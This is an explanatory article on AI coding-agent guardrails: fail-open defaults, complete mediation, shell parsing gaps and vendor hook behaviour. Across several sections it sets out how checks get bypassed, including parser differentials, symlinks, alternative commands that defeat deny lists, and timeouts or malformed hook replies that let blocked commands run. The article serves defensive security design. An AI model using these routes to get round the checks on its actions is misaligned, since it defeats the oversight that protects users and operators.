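# Fail-open defaults in AI agent guardrails and the principle of complete mediation

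## What an agent guardrail decides and what a reference monitor must guarantee

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model makes tool calls, which are structured requests to run a tool, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request. A guardrail is a check outside the model that decides whether a proposed tool call may run. Its value depends heavily on what happens to an action when the check itself fails, and on whether every action reaches the check. Security engineers faced the same problems on shared computers in the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary for agents comes from their work, including fail-safe defaults, complete mediation and the reference monitor.

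### One tool call, from output to effect

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to run a project's tests. The harness, the ordinary software around the model that receives its tool calls and carries them out, sends the model this request and a list of available tools. The model replies with text in an agreed format that names the shell tool and gives one argument, the command that starts the test runner. The command has not run yet. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares this point to the system-call boundary of an operating system, the fixed interface through which programs reach files, processes and the network.

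The harness passes the call to the guardrail before running the command. The guardrail may be a list of rules inside the harness, a separate service or a second language model. It may also be a hook, a user-supplied program that the harness runs at a fixed point, for example before each tool call. The guardrail returns a verdict: allow, deny or ask a person.

If the guardrail allows the command, the harness passes it to a shell, perhaps inside a sandbox (operating-system limits on the files, processes and network that a program can reach). The shell parses the text independently of the guardrail and starts the test runner, which executes whatever code the project's test files contain. That code may write to disk or open network connections, but the guardrail checked only the one-line command and doesn't check these later actions. The harness then returns the test output to the model, which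 uses it to choose its next action.

Authorisation engineers divide this work between a decision point, which evaluates the request, and an enforcement point, which acts on the answer. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies Oathpost, a governance layer for agents that follows this division. Its decision point is a web service, and its enforcement point is a client library that wraps each tool so that every call goes to the service first. In the test-running example, the guardrail is the decision point and the harness is the enforcement point. When the guardrail is down, the harness alone determines what the system does.

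### Four outcomes

Write the guardrail as a function *c*(*a*, *s*), where *a* is the proposed call and *s* is everything else the check consults, such as the policy and the user's role. The function has four possible outcomes:

*c*(*a*, *s*) ∈ {allow, deny, ask, no verdict}

A guardrail check produces no verdict when it crashes, times out, cannot parse its input or gives an unreadable answer. The harness needs its own rule for turning each outcome into an effect. It runs the action on allow, blocks it on deny, and waits for a person's reply on ask. The designer has to choose what the harness does when there is no verdict. A harness that fails open lets the action run, and one that fails closed blocks it.

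A definition of a guardrail can easily omit the fourth outcome, in which the check itself fails. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small deterministic checks, called gates, that take a tool's name, its arguments and the state of a database and return either allow or reject. A gate can also raise an exception, in which case the implementation records the error and runs the call. The stated reason is to keep bugs in the gates from causing new false blocks. That is defensible in an experiment where only accidental bugs cause crashes. But where an outsider can influence the arguments, any input that crashes a gate also lets the call run.

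A verdict counts only if the harness receives it by its deadline. In Shaw's tests, which injected faults such as crashes and network partitions, the service made and recorded 4,548 decisions (3.6% of the total) that reached the client after its two-second limit. Overload can also leave the client without a verdict. Each worker admits 64 requests at once and rejects the next with an error that the client cannot tell from an outage. A client that fails open will retry at most twice and then run the call unchecked, even though the service is only busy.

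### Three ways for a check to fail

A guardrail cannot properly check an action if it cannot determine what the action would do. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean to verify guardrails, could not determine the effects of general shell commands, market orders without a price, or tools whose effects nobody had reviewed, so it failed closed on those calls. This form of the problem is manageable because the check detected that it could not determine the effect.

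A parser differential is harder to deal with. The check and the program that executes the input interpret it differently, so the check approves one action and the program performs another. A fail-closed setting has no effect because the harness has received an ordinary allow.

In other cases the guardrail can read the action but no verdict arrives, because a service is down, a hook crashes, or a model acting as judge sends back an empty reply. The fail-open or fail-closed rule governs these cases, provided that the missing verdict is still recognizable as missing when the rule is applied. If the code that reads the judge's reply turns an empty one into an ordinary allow, later fail-closed guards don't trigger, because they receive what appears to be a valid verdict. An auditor who finds checks around a model call, including a guardrail's, has only weak evidence that they are the right ones.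 Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. They found that 82% of these call sites had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% enforced everything their task required.

In the remaining case, the harness never consults the guardrail. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents and found access checks inside individual tools, so a file write that one tool blocked could go through the shell instead. For an action that takes such a route, *c* has no value. Fail-closed behaviour doesn't help because nothing has crashed, and neither do stricter rules.

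### Default-deny and fail-closed are separate properties

The default rule determines what a working guardrail does with an action that no rule matches. People often confuse it with the rule for a broken guardrail, but the two can produce opposite results. For example, a policy might allow the test command and a few others and deny everything else. When the agent proposes a deployment command, no rule matches, so the guardrail denies it. If a typo in the rules file later makes the guardrail crash when it loads, and the harness fails open, the same command runs.

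| Event | Default-deny, fails closed | Default-deny, fails open | Default-allow, fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule allows the call | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| No rule matches the call | Blocked | Blocked | Runs |
| The check crashes | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |

The middle system passes every test run while the check is working. Oathpost keeps the two choices in separate settings. A role's mode determines whether policy decisions take effect, and its fail mode determines what the client does when it gets no answer. As Shaw reports, the default fail mode lets the call run and records the missing answer, so a role that enforces its policy still fails open until an operator changes the fail mode.

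Access control standards also make this distinction. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, defines four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no policy applies, and Indeterminate when evaluation fails. It prescribes a response to the last two only for enforcement points with a declared bias, and leaves the behaviour of a basic enforcement point undefined. Even if a product conforms to ACAL, a buyer still has to find out what it does when evaluation fails.

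### Anderson's three requirements

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out what a check must guarantee before anyone can rely on it. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences were aimed at outsiders, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access, who could write programs that subverted the operating system. A coding agent is in a similar position because it can also write and run programs on the machine that is supposed to constrain it.

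The panel's proposal was the reference monitor. Under this concept, a mechanism validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can take the form of a matrix. Its rows are subjects, such as users and programs, its columns are objects, such as files and devices, and each cell holds the permitted operations, such as read or write. Anderson placed three requirements on any mechanism that implements the concept:

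- **Tamperproof.** If someone can alter the mechanism, its answers are worthless.
- **Always invoked.** If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and small enough to verify.
- **Small enough to verify.** Analysts must be able to examine and test the mechanism completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

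The trusted computing base, the modern term for Anderson's security apparatus, consists of all the components whose failure could break the security policy. Under the clause about suspended checks, if an agent harness skips the guardrail for a list of supposedly safe programs, every program on that list joins the trusted computing base. If the list includes a test runner, the project's test files join too, and the agent may have just written them.

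Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which amounts to a simple reference monitor. But the program relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. The same objection applies to calling a whole agent harness the reference monitor.

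Current US guidance still includes the requirements. CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the control from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue, with wording very close to Anderson's. But none of the catalogue's baselines includes the control, so an organisation can satisfy even the high baseline without a reference monitor.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

Three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* offered eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. It presented them as warnings. A violation deserves careful review, though the review may find it harmless. Fail-safe defaults, economy of mechanism and complete mediation bear most directly on guardrails.

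Fail-safe defaults means "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. They argued that an error in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, so a user soon complains, while an error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let something through, which nobody sees in normal use. The principle is worded as a rule about defaults, but the reasoning extends to a broken check, because a guardrail that fails closed stops work and attracts attention, while one that fails open leaves the agent working as usual.

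Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as simple and small as possible. Ordinary use does not include attempts at improper access, so months of smooth operation do not reveal unwanted access paths. Finding them takes line-by-line inspection, which is feasible only when the design is small. This is Anderson's requirement of verifiability, stated as a design principle for programmers.

Complete mediation is the principle that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also concluded that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request.

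Saltzer and Schroeder also urged scepticism towards proposals to save time by remembering the result of an authority check, because the system must update every remembered result if the authority changes. A harness does this kind of remembering when it stores "allow" for the test command after one approval. The person approved a string of text, but its effect depends on test files that the agent edits as part of its job, so the stored answer can be out of date even if the command hasn't changed. Cached settings can also become outdated. Oathpost's client caches each role's fail mode, so an operator who switches a role to fail closed depends on the client refreshing its copy.

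### Why agents strain these principles

Anderson's matrix depends on each request naming an object and an operation. A call to a dedicated file tool comes close to doing this. But a shell command is a small program, and its text may not name the objects it will access, so the guardrail must either infer them or judge the command by its text alone.

Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor can conflict when applied to agent guardrails. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call without using a language model to decide, and evaluates it against Anderson's criteria. The paper acknowledges that the monitor is only partly tamperproof, and that the part small enough to verify matches only surface syntax, which an adversary can evade. A language model could better guess what a command means, but nobody can examine a model as completely as Anderson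 required. *Causality Laundering* (2026) reports that ARM, a proxy between the model's client and its tools, satisfies all three requirements. ARM runs in a separate process and applies four deterministic layers of policy. The paper's conclusion assumes that there is no other path to the tools.

A further difficulty is establishing where a request came from. Anderson's concept assumed that every user is positively identified at all times. The developer in the test-running example has logged in properly, and the harness runs every command with the developer's authority. But the idea for a particular command may have come from a web page, a code comment or the error message of a failed test. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. Li and colleagues observe that the model receives the user's request, tool output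 and file contents as one input and cannot reliably distinguish them. A rule in the model's own instructions is therefore no substitute for an outside check, since injected text arrives through the same channel and can override the rule. An outside check avoids that weakness, but the tool call it receives carries the developer's identity regardless of who prompted it.

Even a guardrail that sees every action therefore has to decide with partial information. *Kairos* (2026) proposes a monitor at the boundary where the agent's input and output leave an isolated environment, because a monitor at the tool dispatcher sees only the actions that the agent declares. Moving the monitor improves coverage but does not supply the missing context. Whether an effect is authorised often depends on where data came from, which the monitor can only approximate, and on what the user intended, which nobody can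 fully specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or deny actions will therefore make errors, usually measured by the false-negative rate (the share of harmful actions it allows) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks). With the same information, a stricter threshold generally lowers the false-negative rate but raises the false-positive rate, so the monitor blocks more of the developer's harmless actions, such as starting a test run.

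## Reading the action before judging it

A guardrail has to determine what a tool call would do before it can apply a policy to it. Shell commands make this difficult because a command's effect depends on its text, the shell, the programs it starts and the files that exist when it runs.

### Why a command's text is not its effect

Suppose a coding agent proposes `wc -l docs/*.md`, which counts the lines in a project's Markdown files. Before `wc` runs, the shell replaces the pattern `docs/*.md` with the names of the matching files, a step called expansion, so the same text covers different files once someone adds a new one. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019), which presents a formal model of the standard Unix shell language, describes expansion as a four-stage process that is mutually recursive with evaluation, because expanding a word can require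 running a command, which in turn requires expanding that command's words. By the paper's count, the parts of the standard that concern the shell use "unspecified" 70 times and "undefined" 17 times, so two shells can both conform to the standard and still treat the same line differently.

Nesting puts one command inside another. In `echo "Built on $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` first and inserts its output into the text that `echo` prints. A guardrail that checks only the first word misses `date`. The first word can also name a wrapper, which is a program that starts another program. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` starts `npm test` and stops it if it is still running after 30 seconds.

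The text of some commands shows almost nothing about what they will do. `npm test` tells the package manager npm to run whatever the project's configuration file lists under `test`, which doesn't appear in the command. File names can mislead too. If `notes.txt` is a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another path), `cat notes.txt` prints the file at that other path, which the command doesn't show.

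### Parser differentials

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, treats the valid inputs of a program as a formal language and the code that handles them as a recogniser for that language. Momot, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, define parser differentials as cases where "two or more components of a system fail to interpret input equivalently". A guardrail and a shell are two such components. Write *P*<sub>check</sub>(*s*) for the list of commands that the check extracts from a string *s*, and *P*<sub>shell</sub>(*s*) for the list that the shell runs. The guardrail judges the first list, so its verdict applies to the real execution only if

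*P*<sub>check</sub>(*s*) = *P*<sub>shell</sub>(*s*)

The problem is much older than agents. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) describes a flaw in the certificates that identify websites. A certificate authority read a site's full name and approved it, but some browsers stopped reading at a special character in the middle and accepted the certificate as valid for a different, well-known site. The authority and the browsers both handled ordinary certificates correctly, and disagreed only on certificates built to expose the difference.

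Whether a builder can prove that the two parsers agree depends on their grammars. An algorithm can decide whether two simple grammars, called deterministic context-free, describe the same language, but no general algorithm exists for more expressive ones. Sassaman and colleagues concluded that a monitor which imitates its target's parsing replaces one undecidable problem with another. Their tool for checking database queries, Dejector, avoids the imitation by using the database's own grammar, but this ties it to one revision of the database's parser. Using a shell's parser in the same way would settle where each command begins and ends, but expansion would still happen later.

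In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) measured the disagreement between checker and shell in eight production coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. All eight parse a command, judge the result and then pass the original string to a shell, which parses it again. The test framework ran each input through the vendor's unmodified checker and, separately, through Bash in an isolated container. It recorded a violation when the checker allowed a command whose observed effects broke the policy. Li traced the violations to 17 root causes, seven of them parser differentials. One was a defect in a parsing library shared by Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, which made a second command look like part of the first command's arguments.

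The most widespread problem was that some programs developers think of as read-only accept an argument that names an output file or another program to launch. Better parsing would not have fixed this, because a check can parse such a command exactly as the shell does and still be wrong about its effect. Of 55 cases of this type, Continue's checker allowed 9, Mistral Vibe's allowed 20, and the other six allowed between 39 and 47 each.

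In Codex CLI, a command that matched an allow rule also ran outside the read-only sandbox the user had selected. The sandbox alone had prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases, but the matching rule switched it off in 39 of them.

Li then had two language models drive the real products. With restriction rules configured, the forbidden effect occurred in 56 of 66 trials. In six of the other ten, a model declined to issue any command. The prompts asked for the commands directly, so the trials show that the effects are reachable but don't measure how often a prompt injection would succeed.

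### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. Likewise, no checker can always correctly tell whether a script will write to a given file. Suppose one could, and it were given a script that runs some program *X*, which never touches the file, and then writes to the file. The script writes to the file if and only if *X* finishes, so the checker could decide whether any program finishes. This is the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can solve. The limit applies to shell scripts because they have loops and variables and can start any interpreter.

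The theorem rules out a static check that always returns a verdict, never allows a harmful command and never blocks a harmless one. A check can still be right every time it allows a command if it can also return "cannot tell", in which case the harness denies the command or asks about it. Such a check will still fail to recognise some harmless commands. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, built a gate on this principle that marks pipelines, subshells and command substitutions as undecidable instead of guessing. Many pipelines are easy to analyse, so this design owes more to a preference for simplicity than to the theorem.

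The theorem also does not apply to a sufficiently restricted language. If a guardrail accepts only a few known programs with known options, it can easily check whether a command is in that set. Properties of a command's text, such as whether it contains a semicolon, are decidable too, but they reveal little about the command's effects.

Sassaman and colleagues argued that no "80/20" engineering approximation works for an undecidable input problem. Their argument is persuasive for a check that allows what it does not understand, because an attacker can look for inputs in the other 20%. If a check instead blocks what it does not understand, its errors affect ordinary users, so it matters most how often ordinary commands are hard to read. Li built a strict gate that could recognise and admit 343 of 456 read-only steps in recorded agent runs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software-repair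 tasks.

### Claude Code's Bash rules, step by step

Anthropic documents the matcher in Claude Code, its terminal coding agent, in enough detail to trace a command through it. Suppose a developer has added the allow rule `Bash(npm test *)`, and the model proposes `cd packages/api && timeout 30 npm test`.

1. Claude Code splits the line at the shell's operators, which include `&&`, `||`, semicolons, pipes and newlines. This gives two parts, `cd packages/api` and `timeout 30 npm test`.
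2. It strips wrappers on a fixed list, such as `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup`, which leaves `npm test` in the second part.
3. It compares the parts with the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. The first match in that order decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.
4. Neither part matches a deny or ask rule here. The allow rule covers `npm test`, and a built-in list of read-only commands covers `cd` into a directory inside the project. Every part has passed, so the command runs without a prompt.

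The list of wrappers is deliberately short and omits tools such as `npx` and `docker exec`. These tools also run their arguments as a command, so a broad allow rule for one of them covers whatever command follows it. If the proposed command sent its output to `results.txt`, Claude Code would also check that file against the rules for editing files, as though the agent had written to it directly.

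Some combinations trigger a permission prompt even though each part is read-only. Changing to another directory and then running `git` triggers one because `git` can execute programs configured in that directory's repository. An unquoted wildcard in a command such as `sort` or `find` also triggers one because it could expand into an option that writes or deletes files.

If Claude Code cannot parse all of a command, it asks the user for approval instead of treating the command as read-only. It also asks about any command over 10,000 characters, which is too long for it to analyze. An incomplete line such as `npm test &&` cannot be parsed, so Claude Code asks for approval even if a rule allows `npm test`.

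Claude Code also reads allow rules narrowly and deny rules broadly:

| Situation | Allow rule | Deny rule |
|---|---|---|
| Command with several parts | Every part must be allowed | One matching part blocks the command, even inside a loop or substitution |
| Variable assignment before the command | Matches only if the variable is on a known-safe list | Matches after any assignment |
| File path that goes through a symbolic link | Both the requested path and the real file must match | A match on either one blocks access |
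| Directory pattern such as `src/**` | Covers that directory only at the top level | Covers directories of that name at any depth |
| Path pattern that Claude Code cannot use | Approves nothing | Still protects that exact path |

These asymmetries push errors towards extra prompts and denials, but a text rule still cannot control what a program does. A rule against commands that begin with `git push` does not match a push written another way, and Anthropic states that a deny rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, a rule that denies reading a file covers the built-in file tools and recognised commands such as `cat`, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic directs users to the operating-system sandbox for restrictions that must hold regardless of the command text.

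### Why deny lists suffer more when parsing fails

When a guardrail cannot parse a command well enough to match it to a rule, the outcome depends on how the guardrail treats unmatched commands. Suppose it cannot parse `wc -l docs/*.md`. If it runs only commands that match an allow rule, it blocks this one. If it runs everything except commands that match a deny rule, it lets this one through. That is harmless for `wc`, but the guardrail would also run a forbidden command that it could not parse. A guardrail that asks somebody to approve unmatched commands falls in between. It would ask about a forbidden command that it should have denied, and the outcome would depend on how carefully that person answers.

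Deny lists can fail even when the matching works perfectly. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) defines a deny rule as a function from a command and its arguments to true or false, so the rule matches what the command looks like and contains no information about what it does. Many commands can have the same effect, and a list blocks only the ones its author thought of. Chen and Lin collected 1,709 deny lists from GitHub, had a language model propose alternatives to the blocked commands, and ran the proposals in a sandbox to confirm that they had the same effect. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they targeted. Completing a list would take 217 additional commands on average.

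Authors deliberately left some versatile programs off their lists because the agent needed them for ordinary work, so a longer list would not necessarily be better. The study covers only file operations, and it infers what authors wanted to block from what their lists blocked.

Allow lists have a different weakness, false matches. If a parser mistakes two commands for one harmless command, the allow rule matches and the guardrail grants permission. The shared library defect that Li found had this effect and also hid the second command from deny rules. An allow rule that names a program without limiting its arguments also permits more than its author probably intended.

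Li's results give a rough comparison of the two approaches. On 968 adversarial commands, Gemini CLI's checker allowed 4.2% under a read-only allow list and 22.3% under a broad allow list with deny rules. Qwen Code's figures were 43.3% and 87.0%. Four other checkers also allowed more under the broad list, and two did not change. But Li selected the harmful cases under the read-only policy, so part of the increase comes from actions that the looser policy deliberately permits.

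Stricter checkers interrupt the user more often. Codex CLI sent 23% of 161 ordinary read-only commands to the user and Mistral Vibe sent 17%, and each wrongly allowed 2 of 316 commands that were not read-only. The checkers under the same policy that interrupted on fewer than 4% of the read-only commands wrongly allowed between 12 and 53 of the 316.

### Disclosed matching flaws

Claude Code's deny rules have twice failed to account for symbolic links. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) describes how the agent could reach a denied file through a link. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) describes incomplete enforcement in the same situation, which a later release fixed. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* reports a separate flaw in which Claude Code prompted the user when a command had more subcommands than it would analyze, even if a deny rule should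 have blocked the command.

Other products have had similar problems. The security firm Adversa AI found that text filters in 10 of 11 open-source agents interpreted commands differently from Bash, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). The exception was Continue, but its checker later allowed 9 of Li's 55 argument cases, so passing one set of tests does not show that a checker is reliable. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten* (2026) covers five advisories from mid-October 2026 about flaws in which the approval step did not check what eventually ran. Two of these flaws came from the way allow lists parsed commands.

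Li counted 171 public advisories about bypassed shell approval between July 2025 and October 2026. One open-source agent, OpenClaw, accounts for 113 of them. A product's count depends on how closely researchers examined it as well as how many flaws it had, so the counts are a poor basis for ranking products.

### What a builder can do instead

The command `wc -l docs/*.md` is a useful test of the alternatives because it is harmless but contains a pattern that normally only the shell expands.

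A builder can replace the shell string with a typed tool. The model would call a tool named `count_lines` with a list of paths, and the guardrail would receive the operation and its objects in separate fields, with no quoting or expansion to misread. This could improve reliability as well as security. *QuoteBench* (2026) uses 56 tasks in which quoting and escaping can damage a command between the model and the shell. Correct escaping and a temporary script each eliminated the damage, but both require control over the point where the harness passes text to the shell.

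Typed tools limit what an agent can do, because someone has to write and maintain a tool for each operation, and agents are useful partly because they can combine hundreds of existing programs. Typed fields can also be misread. Jing's gate accepts both typed requests and commands that a separate component has translated into typed actions. At one stage the two routes treated a field as having different roles, and the same request received opposite verdicts. In Jing's execution test, consulting the gate reduced escapes from 25 to zero across 65 payloads and blocked no harmless payloads. The gate still cannot carry state from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system.

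Another option is to keep the existing programs and remove the shell. The harness gives the operating system a program name and a list of arguments, in this case `wc`, `-l` and `docs/*.md`. Without a shell, nothing expands the pattern, so `wc` looks for a file named `*.md` in `docs` and reports an error. The harness has to find the matching files and pass their names, and it also has to set up any pipes and redirections. Removing the shell removes the second parse of the command line, but `wc` still interprets its own arguments. If the program being run is itself a shell or an interpreter, the original problem returns.

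A stricter design, used in Li's ShellPlan, accepts only a subset of the shell's grammar and executes only what it has recognised. ShellPlan compiles the line once into a structured plan, which here contains one program, one option and one pattern. It checks that the policy allows `wc` and that `-l` is an approved option, expands the pattern, and checks the arguments again. It then starts `wc` directly from the plan, without passing any text to a shell. ShellPlan refers anything outside the subset to the user.

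ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 harmful test commands. In a benchmark with ten models, attacks succeeded in 62 of 90 runs without a guardrail and in none with ShellPlan, which added a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task. Li developed both the gate and these attack suites. Two earlier audit rounds found 14 security flaws in previous versions. In a separate evaluation on recorded agent runs, with the protocol fixed in advance, ShellPlan admitted 348 commands and wrongly allowed no actions, apart from five routine updates to Git's index file that the design permits.

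The subset excludes much ordinary work. Agents running on ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. With ShellPlan, the six most capable models completed 56 of 60 tasks, while the four smaller ones completed 18 of 40, down from 33. ShellPlan rejected at least one command in 54 of the harmless runs. Agents still completed the task in 36 of those runs, 27 of them by rewriting the command. In one set of recorded runs, ShellPlan admitted none of 108 read-only steps because the agent began every command with `cd`, which the subset does not support. Reimplementing the shell also introduces differences from Bash. One admitted command was safe but printed different output.

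A builder can also resolve names to objects before checking them. For the line count, the guardrail would expand `docs/*.md`, follow any symbolic links and judge the resulting files. If `docs/guide.md` is a link to a file outside the project, the guardrail checks the outside file and can refuse. It has to resolve names as close as possible to the moment the program opens the files, because another process may replace a file or link after the check. Jing's gate ties an approval to the file system's identifying numbers for each object, and the approval works only once. ShellPlan resolves the targets of redirected output again as it opens them. In a stress test that kept swapping a directory for a link, it made no writes outside the project in 1,000 rounds, but 741 rounds ended in an unhandled error. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar check for Claude Code's file tools.

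A builder can combine these measures, and ShellPlan uses several of them. None can determine what `npm test` will do, because that depends on the project's own code. For this reason, ShellPlan's proof that a command writes only where the policy permits does not cover such programs. In the evaluation on recorded runs, under a policy that also allowed the Python test runner pytest, the 398 admitted commands made 44 file changes, all from pytest. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) addresses the same limit by observing a command's effects in isolation instead of predicting them from its text.

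## Deciding what happens when the check returns no verdict

Even a guardrail that reads every command correctly can fail to return a verdict, and the harness must then run or block the action without one. Many agent products run it by default. That choice is easiest to defend when failures are random, since they rarely coincide with harmful actions, and much harder when the person who wants the harmful action can also cause the failure.

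### How a verdict goes missing

Take a hook that checks each shell command. The harness starts the hook as a separate program, sends it the proposed call and waits for an exit code, which is the number a program returns when it ends. The hook can also print a reply in JSON, a text format for structured data. If the hook works but cannot parse the command, it can still answer with an ask or a deny. In the following cases the harness gets no usable answer:

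- The hook crashes, for example because a library it needs is not installed.
- The hook runs past its time limit. The default limit is 30 seconds in GitHub's Copilot and 600 seconds in Codex, according to OpenAI's *Hooks*.
- The harness cannot find the program, often because someone mistyped its path.
- The reply is malformed, so the harness cannot parse it.
- The configuration is invalid, so the harness never registers the hook.
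- The hook depends on a remote service that it cannot reach.

Invalid configuration is easy to miss because it produces no error when a tool call runs. If one entry in a directory of Copilot hook files is malformed, Copilot drops that entry and loads the others. The command-line version prints a warning when it loads the file, but every later call proceeds without the dropped hook. A mistyped path is easier to notice because Claude Code shows an error notice each time it fails to start the hook program. Anthropic advises developers to watch for this notice when a new policy hook first runs.

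A working hook can also fail to block a call because it uses the wrong exit code. Unix programs conventionally return 1 to signal failure. In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks a tool call. Exit code 1 without a valid JSON decision counts as an error in the hook, and the call continues. OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, follows the same rule. In Copilot, however, a command hook that returns 1 blocks the call. Copilot and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can both load hooks written for Claude Code, so the same script can block a command in one product and allow it in another.

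### Documented defaults

Vendors' defaults differ between products and sometimes within a single product. Cursor's *Hooks* describes a `failClosed` setting for each hook, which is false by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes auto-review, in which a second agent decides whether Codex may take an action outside its sandbox. OpenAI's *Quickstart* covers Guardrails, a separate library that checks a model's input, output and tool calls. NVIDIA's *Exceptions and Error Handling* covers a comparable library, NeMo Guardrails. The Codex entries reflect documentation from May 2026, and the OpenAI Guardrails entries reflect documentation from February 2026.

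| Check | Failures after which the action continues | Failures after which it stops | Setting that makes it fail closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor hooks | Crash, timeout, invalid JSON | None | `failClosed: true` |
| Claude Code command and HTTP hooks | Crash, missing program, timeout, invalid JSON, failed web request | None, with an exception on Windows | `onFailure: "block"` |
| Copilot command hooks | Timeout, unparseable output | Crash or any other error exit | None for timeouts |
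| Copilot HTTP hooks | Network error, timeout, error status | None | None; GitHub suggests choosing between hook types |
| Codex auto-review | None | Failure to build the prompt, failed review session, unparseable answer, timeout | Already fails closed |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Any failure to execute | None | `raise_guardrail_errors=True` |
| NeMo Guardrails | No general default given | Failed language-model call, which returns an error message | No general setting given |

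When a hook returns no verdict and the action continues, other checks may still apply. In Claude Code and the command-line version of Copilot, the call still goes through the ordinary permission rules, which may deny it or ask the user. Copilot's cloud version runs each job in a temporary sandbox with every tool permission granted in advance, so after a hook times out, only the sandbox and its network firewall limit the call.

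Anthropic's `onFailure` setting requires Claude Code 2.1.295 or later. When it is set to `"block"`, Claude Code stops a tool call if the call's hook cannot start, times out, prints invalid JSON or returns any exit code other than 0 or 2, even if the hook also printed a decision to allow the call. Ordinary text does not count as a failure, so a hook that prints the word "deny" and exits with 0 does not stop the call. A developer can test the setting by pointing a hook at a script that does not exist and asking the agent to run a harmless command, which Claude Code should block.

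On Windows, Claude Code's default can depend on whether Git Bash, a shell that comes with Git for Windows, is installed. Without it, a failed hook can block the call even if nobody has set `onFailure`. Once someone installs Git for Windows, a hook that relied on this behaviour stops blocking when it fails. Setting `onFailure` to `"block"` makes a failed hook block in either case. On November 3, Anthropic (2026) extended the setting to callbacks in its Agent SDK, a library for building agents. Previously, a callback that failed let the action run.

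Copilot's command hooks fail closed on a crash and fail open on a timeout, even if an administrator installed the hook as company policy. This gives an attacker a reason to slow the check down instead of crashing it. Copilot also ignores output that it cannot parse. If a hook prints two decisions, Copilot joins them into invalid JSON and applies neither.

OpenAI Guardrails calls its default "Fail-Safe Mode". In this mode, a check that cannot run returns the same value as a check that found nothing wrong, so later code cannot tell them apart. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" for the opposite policy, refusing access unless something grants it. The strict mode, "Fail-Secure", raises an error, but the action can still go ahead if the developer's program catches the error and continues.

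NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library is harder to classify as fail-open or fail-closed. By default, it catches the error when a language-model call fails and returns "Internal server error." NVIDIA's guidance on exceptions covers how to report a violation that a check has found, but not what happens by default when the check itself fails. A buyer would have to test each check to find out.

Products also handle the answer "ask" differently. Copilot's cloud version treats it as a denial because nobody is there to reply. Codex hooks that run before a tool call do not support it, so Codex marks the hook as failed and continues the call. Cursor's general pre-tool hook accepts "ask" but does not enforce it. In Codex or Cursor, a call that the hook's author wanted a person to decide on could therefore run without anyone approving it.

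### Cursor's failures in both directions

In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a report on Cursor's public forum, a user described a hook they had written to block pushes to a remote repository. The hook copied the blocked command into its reply without escaping special characters. When those characters made the reply invalid JSON, Cursor 2.5.17 ran the command the hook had tried to deny. A staff member confirmed the problem and wrote that for security hooks, "fail-open behavior is the wrong default." Cursor has since documented a `failClosed` option, which covers invalid JSON but remains off by default.

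The command's own text determined whether the reply was valid, so anyone who could influence the command, for instance through prompt injection, could also influence whether the check failed.

*Race condition silently disables hooks that exit quickly* reports another lost denial, in Cursor 3.11.19. Cursor sometimes handled a hook's exit before it had read all the hook's output, so a fast hook could print a denial and exit successfully, and Cursor would still run the command. Staff confirmed the bug and suggested that hooks wait about 50 milliseconds before exiting, though they said this would not fully fix it. They also advised against relying on a deny hook alone to block risky commands.

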